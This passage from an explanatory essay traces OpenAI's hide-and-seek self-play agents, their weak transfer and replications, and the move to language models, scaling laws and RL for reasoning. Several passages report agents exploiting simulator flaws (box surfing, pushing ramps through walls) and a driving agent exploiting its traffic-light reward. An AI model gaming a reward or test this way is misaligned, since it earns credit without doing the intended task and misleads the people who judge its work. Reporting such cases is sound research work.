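The last row is the most surprising because the hiders had already learned to build shelters out of boxes, yet an agent trained from scratch learned the shelter-building task slightly faster than they did. OpenAI acknowledged that its agent could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek but couldn't use this skill elsewhere after a small amount of further training.

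Baker and colleagues attributed the mixed transfer results to skills that were "entangled" and hard to fine-tune. For example, a hider might learn to drag a box into a gap when the seekers are frozen and a teammate is nearby, without learning a separate skill for putting a box wherever it is wanted. They suggested that the three modest gains came from reusing features, such as a good internal representation of where objects are, and that doing better on the other two tasks would require reusing skills.

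An experiment in the paper's appendix fits this explanation. The researchers took a network from the first stage, when the agents could only run and chase, and trained it on the two construction tasks. It did about as well as one that had gone on to learn about forts and ramps, so whatever helped with those tasks was mostly in place before the agents used any tools. This is strong evidence against the hope that an arms race would build up general skills, at least in a world this small.

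### Was it tool use?

The agents used tools in the ordinary sense. They moved objects in a sensible order to achieve a goal, without any reward for moving them. But OpenAI had given them boxes that could form a wall, ramps of a useful height, and single actions for grabbing and locking. The agents learned how to use these in hide-and-seek, which is narrower than learning to use tools in general.

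Baker and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and conceded that the space of strategies was bounded, so the environment would probably not produce more than the six stages. They also said the agents needed an enormous amount of experience, because the reward is only loosely connected to the behaviour it eventually produces. For example, a hider that drags one box a short distance is no better hidden than before.

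The agents also exploited flaws in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, describes several cases. In early versions, hiders escaped by running away forever, so the final game penalises leaving the arena. Hiders also learned to push ramps through the walls, which left the seekers without any.

Surfing also belongs on this list, because nobody can ride a box across a room by pulling on it while standing on top. The fifth stage depends on this quirk and the sixth is a defence against it, so in a more realistic simulator the agents might have stopped at the fourth. RL reinforces exploiting a bug just as it reinforces a clever strategy, because both earn the same reward. That matters for Sutskever's larger proposal, since a society of agents would have far more rules to exploit and its designers would find the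 exploits harder to notice.

### Replications

The first four stages are reproducible. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, used the original environment and settings on their own training system and reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI had. They reported no surfing. When they doubled the size of the arena, agents trained on the same hardware took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. This wasn't a fully independent check, because one of the researchers, Yi Wu, had worked on the original.

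Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, gave the agents the ability to fly and reproduced chasing and fort building. But they rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows, and trained them through four levels of increasing difficulty. Without those levels, the hiders only ran away. The researchers reported that forts appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but OpenAI's figure counted episodes and is equivalent to about 6 billion steps. Their agents learned much faster mainly because the rewards and levels guided them toward building forts, so the result is weak evidence about whether forts emerge from competition.

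### Did richer worlds help?

OpenAI hoped that skills would become easier to reuse if agents needed them in more situations. DeepMind tested something close to this with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own landscapes and games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes how DeepMind trained agents from scratch on about 700,000 games, some competitive and some cooperative, then tested them on games they had never played.

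Hide-and-seek was one of the new games, and the agents got better at both roles as they trained on other games, although some of those games rewarded seeing another player. In another test, an agent had to reach a higher floor with no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up. This may have been luck as much as insight. The agents failed when they needed to build several ramps or bridge a gap.

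The XLand agent's fine-tuning results were much better than OpenAI's. On a set of hand-designed tasks, agents trained from scratch for 100 million steps, about half an hour, got 9% of the maximum conceivable score. The XLand agent got 39% with no practice and 77% after half an hour of fine-tuning. Transfer therefore improved a lot, but only between tasks in the same simulated world with the same controls.

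It's less clear that competition was responsible. An algorithm kept choosing new training tasks to suit the agent's current ability, and in one experiment, removing it reduced performance by about 65%. Stooke and colleagues didn't run a similar experiment that removed the other players.

Later work shows that agents can get some of the same benefit without opponents, from generated tasks of the right difficulty. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on randomly generated 2D physics puzzles, in which it uses motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one. They selected puzzles by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of success. This quantity is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, which is also what makes an even match informative in self-play.

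The agent solved most of the small handmade puzzles it had never seen, but did much worse on large ones. Training it further on a new puzzle usually worked better than training an agent from scratch. In one puzzle, a car has to back away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on that puzzle never succeeded in a billion steps, while the general agent succeeded about 5% of the time without practice and soon learned to do it reliably. Matthews and colleagues point out that only two of the 74 puzzles showed such a dramatic difference, and on at least one puzzle the general agent learned more slowly.

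Recent results from self-play in simulated driving are mixed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained agents only on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with no human driving data. On two other benchmarks, they did worse than Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that trained on synthetic maps. They could cross junctions without collisions, but they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other cars to cooperate, a natural result of practising with copies of themselves. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play had no consistent advantage over training one car among other simulated traffic, even with twice as many updates.

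Much of the recent work on general game-playing agents now builds on pretrained models. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, still train StarCraft agents by RL, but a pretrained model uses videos of their games to choose the next task. This worked better than choosing tasks by numerical scores. DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) agent, also built on a pretrained model, practised in one game and improved on most tasks in environments it had not practised in.

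*AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek with pretrained models as the players. The models see the arena as images and, after each round, write advice for the agents in the next one. They built shelters and used ramps within a few games, while OpenAI's agents took 25 million episodes to build shelters and 100 million to use ramps. The pretrained models already knew what shelters and ramps were for and only had to work out how to use them in this arena, so these figures measure different kinds of learning.

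## Why did OpenAI's main effort move to language models?

OpenAI had published a promising language model two months before Sutskever told Musk that self-play was a key path to AGI. OpenAI then worked on both for two years, and Dota, its self-play project, got far more of the computing power. Its main effort moved to language models between early 2019 and late 2020, and no single decision clearly explains the change.

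### From Amazon reviews to GPT-3

OpenAI's language work began with a network trained to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*). Training took four GPUs about a month. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was happy, although nobody had labelled the reviews for it. Tracking mood presumably helps with prediction, since an angry reviewer will probably go on complaining.

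A simple classifier that used the network's units scored 91.8% on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, beating the previous record of 90.2%. The method worked less well on text that was less like its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues attributed this partly to the training data, because product reviews seldom mention hospitality or atmosphere.

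OpenAI developed GPT-1 from this work and published it in June 2018, the same month it announced OpenAI Five. GPT-1 was a transformer, a type of network that processes the words of a passage in parallel, so it runs fast on GPUs. It learned to predict text by training on a few thousand books, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on a small labelled dataset for each task. It beat the previous best on 12 of the 15 scores OpenAI listed. On RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, it raised the record from 53.3 to 59.0.

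GPT-1 could also do some tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method classified about 80% of reviews correctly.

GPT-2 followed in February 2019, two months before OpenAI Five beat OG. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on more than ten times as much data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported its results on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. GPT-2 got 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 was still far behind specialised systems at translation and answering questions, and it sometimes described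 impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. A user could teach it a task without changing its parameters, by putting a few examples in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, which beat every fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up. But on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did about as well as random guessing.

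Brown and colleagues called this ability a form of meta-learning, in which the model learns a broad set of skills in training and uses them to adapt quickly to a new task. Meta-learning was the other main topic of Sutskever's 2018 lecture on self-play, and GPT-3 acquired some of it by learning to predict text.

### Which project was bigger?

GPT-1 trained on eight GPUs, far fewer than OpenAI Five used. The table compares the compute figures that OpenAI, Berner et al., and Brown et al. reported for their own systems.

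| System | Date | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 0.96 | 1 |
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | 770 | about 800 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 | about 3,800 |

GPT-3's figure is an estimate based on six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that makes about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. GPT-3's lead over OpenAI Five is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because OpenAI Five's figure leaves out the computation used to run the Dota games and choose the heroes' moves.

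Brown and colleagues also estimated the compute used to train several earlier language models. The largest estimate was 382 petaflop/s-days for Google's T5-11B, one of the largest language models in 2019. That was about half the compute OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five to play Dota. GPT-3 was the first language model for which OpenAI used more compute than it had for Dota.

### Transfer and data

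OpenAI had good evidence early on that pretraining transferred to other tasks. By June 2018, one pretrained network, with brief fine-tuning, could beat specialised systems at most of the language tasks OpenAI tried. When OpenAI tested transfer from hide-and-seek more than a year later, the gains were small at best, even within the same simulated world.

The comparison slightly favors language models. OpenAI pointed out that the web pages GPT-2 was trained on already contained natural examples of many tasks, so the model had probably seen translations and questions with answers before it was tested on them. But this was also a large part of pretraining's appeal, because people have written down much of what they might want an AI system to do, and very little of that appears in a Dota match.

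Text was also still plentiful, so there was less need to generate data through self-play. Sutskever had argued in 2018 that self-play turns compute into data, which is valuable if data is scarce. GPT-1 used about 5 gigabytes of text and GPT-2 used 40. Self-play also needed a fast simulator for each new domain, and someone had to decide what counted as winning. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, made a related point that it would be very difficult to keep creating datasets and designing objectives for one language task at a time.

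OpenAI had tried to get round the shortage of useful simulators by turning computers and the internet into games. In *The Second Half*, an essay from April 2025, the researcher Shunyu Yao describes two of these projects, Universe and World of Bits. He writes that OpenAI went on to master Dota but never came close to solving web navigation, and that agents trained in one domain couldn't transfer to another. He thinks the agents lacked "priors", the background knowledge that a model gets from language pretraining. Yao joined OpenAI only in 2024, so he is interpreting work done before he arrived, but his explanation fits the hide-and-seek results well.

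Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who had spent most of his time there on robotics, gave more direct testimony. In 2021 he revealed on the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?* that OpenAI had closed its robotics team. OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had made the decision in October 2020. The team's best-known system was a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube 20% to 60% of the time after practising in simulation for the equivalent of 13,000 years.

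Zaremba said the team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". He had come to believe that pretraining gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'", though the hundredfold figure seems to be a figure of speech. He also believed that a lack of data had held robotics back. He thought OpenAI would have continued with robotics if it had been a robotics company, but that some components were missing for AGI.

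The robot hand had no opponent, so Zaremba was talking about self-generated data in general, not self-play specifically. OpenAI also kept working on RL. It told VentureBeat that RL with human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements, was producing faster progress.

### Predictable returns

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave OpenAI a way to forecast what a larger model would achieve. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with enough data and training, the results closely followed

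$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The loss $L$ is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. The constant $N_c$ depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

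Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a cut of about 16%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which is what a model would get if it always gave the correct token a 10% chance. At 15 billion parameters, the loss is 1.93 and the equivalent chance is about 14%. Returns diminish steeply, with a doubling of parameters cutting the loss by only 5% and a halving of the loss requiring roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. But a laboratory could use the formula to estimate the improvement before paying to train the larger model.

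Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice in 2022, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes, giving data a larger share.

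The researchers also found that models did somewhat worse on kinds of text they hadn't trained on, but the gap stayed roughly constant. As a model got better at predicting its own training text, it improved on other kinds of text at about the same rate. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, getting better at the game had barely helped with new tasks.

The scaling laws came too late to explain GPT-1 or GPT-2. They help explain why OpenAI was willing to train GPT-3, although that was still a gamble. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than the biggest model Kaplan and colleagues had tested, and a forecast of its loss didn't guarantee that it would be useful. A former DeepMind employee recalls in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that in 2019 it was "in no way clear" that the approach would succeed. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling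 to the age of research*, that companies love pretraining because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", but that describes the years after GPT-3 better than the decision to train it.

### Something to sell

OpenAI saw uses for language models before it had a product. Its 2019 announcement of GPT-2 listed writing assistants, translation and better speech recognition. Later that year, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. In return, OpenAI would license some of its technology, and the two companies would develop AI on Microsoft's cloud. By 2021, according to VentureBeat, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day.

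It's hard to imagine a similar market for a Dota player. Robotics had a possible but distant market. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, taught a robot to play checkers in 2016, and in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* he calls that work "really far away from any form of commercialization."

There is little evidence that OpenAI began its language work because it expected to sell the models. It presented GPT-1 as a research result, two years before it sold access to GPT-3. Money better explains why OpenAI stayed with language afterwards, since each larger model cost more to train and customers could help pay for it.

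I think transfer is the most important of the four explanations. It appeared first, and without it, abundant text and smoothly falling loss would have mattered little to a company trying to build AGI.

### What Sutskever thought, then and later

Sutskever still thought self-play was important when the scaling paper appeared. In an early 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that AGI would take deep learning "plus some ideas", and that self-play would be one of them. He liked that it could find surprising solutions, and gave the Dota bot and the hide-and-seek agents as examples.

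In the same interview he explained why language models had to be large. A small model first learns spaces, common words and spelling, then some syntax. It begins to learn what the text means only after it has learned these easier patterns. The sentiment unit had appeared when his team enlarged its network from 500 units to about 4,000.

By then, OpenAI's leaders were leaning towards scale, and self-play had gone from a key approach to one useful component. According to a later VentureBeat summary, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that the leaders thought the most promising path to AGI was a system trained on images, text and other data with massive computing resources. A team called Foresight was testing how far more data and compute could take existing methods.

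By November 2025 Sutskever had become more critical of self-play. He told Patel that it had interested him because it could create models from compute alone, without data, but that, at least in its old form, it was "too narrow" and good for little beyond skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. In 2018, by contrast, he had expected a society of competing agents to develop negotiation and politics on the way to general intelligence.

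### What carried over from Dota

GPT-3, like OpenAI Five, was a bet on scale, and some of the same people worked on both. Christopher Berner, Scott Gray, Christopher Hesse and Sutskever co-wrote both the Dota and GPT-3 papers, and Gray also helped write the fast transformer code used in the scaling laws research. Jakub Pachocki, who worked on the sumo wrestlers and OpenAI Five, is now OpenAI's chief scientist (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*).

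In 2022, OpenAI also reused PPO, the algorithm that had trained its Dota agents, to teach a pretrained language model to follow instructions. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. During training, people ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly.

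### RL without an opponent

RL has since become a standard stage in training language models. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual order as pretraining, fine-tuning on examples, and then RL. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made o1 by applying RL to an existing model, GPT-4o, and this kind of training worked best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where the reward is easy to define.

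Sutskever described the basic procedure to Patel. The model works on a problem, perhaps over thousands of steps, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step.

It makes sense to use a grader here instead of an opponent, because winning shows only that one player did better than the other. If two models argue about a sum and both have the wrong answer, one of them still wins, but a grader with an answer key would reward neither.

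A pretrained model also depends less on an evenly matched opponent, because it can already solve some problems and developers can choose ones of suitable difficulty. Suppose it solves a problem in one attempt out of four, scoring 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Relative to the average score of 0.25, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25, so the model can learn from both. An untrained network would fail every time, so every attempt would have an advantage of zero and the network would learn nothing.

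The drawback is that somebody has to supply the problems. Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new RL environments. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but not necessarily at anything else.

Researchers disagree about how far this training generalises. Yao wrote that RL "finally generalizes", because one recipe now works for software engineering, competition mathematics and creative writing. Ashvin Nair, an OpenAI intern in 2017 who later worked on o1, argued in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that RL doesn't generalise beyond the tasks it trains on. They could both be right, because a recipe can work on many tasks when developers train for each of them, even if training on one does little for the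 others.

### Self-play with language models

Sutskever thinks self-play has "found a home" in a different form. His examples to Patel were debate between models and a model rewarded for finding mistakes in another's work. Two experiments from 2025 stayed closer to the original idea.

In *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both invent programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. If the solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the puzzle-setter's reward is $1-s$, or zero if the solver always fails, so the reward is highest for puzzles that are hard but possible. This training used no problems written by people, yet it raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics tests by 15.2 percentage points, so the skills clearly carried over beyond the puzzles. But the answer checker filled much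 of the role that an opponent has in Dota, so the result is stronger evidence about letting a model set its own exercises than about competition.

*SPIRAL*, by Bo Liu and colleagues, is a better test of competition. Their models played simple two-player games against themselves and earned reward only by winning. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. It did better than a model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers suggested that poker had strengthened habits that are also useful in mathematics, such as considering cases one by one and calculating expected values.

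A forum post about Sutskever's talks, *An observation on self-play*, had objected that self-play, unlike language models, had not been shown to generalise beyond its own domains. *SPIRAL* is some evidence that it can, and the transfer from poker to mathematics is much wider than any OpenAI found with hide-and-seek. The gains were modest, though, and a stronger model that had already learned to reason improved by only about 2%. The models had also been trained on a lot of mathematics before they played poker, so the game probably helped them use what they had already learned.
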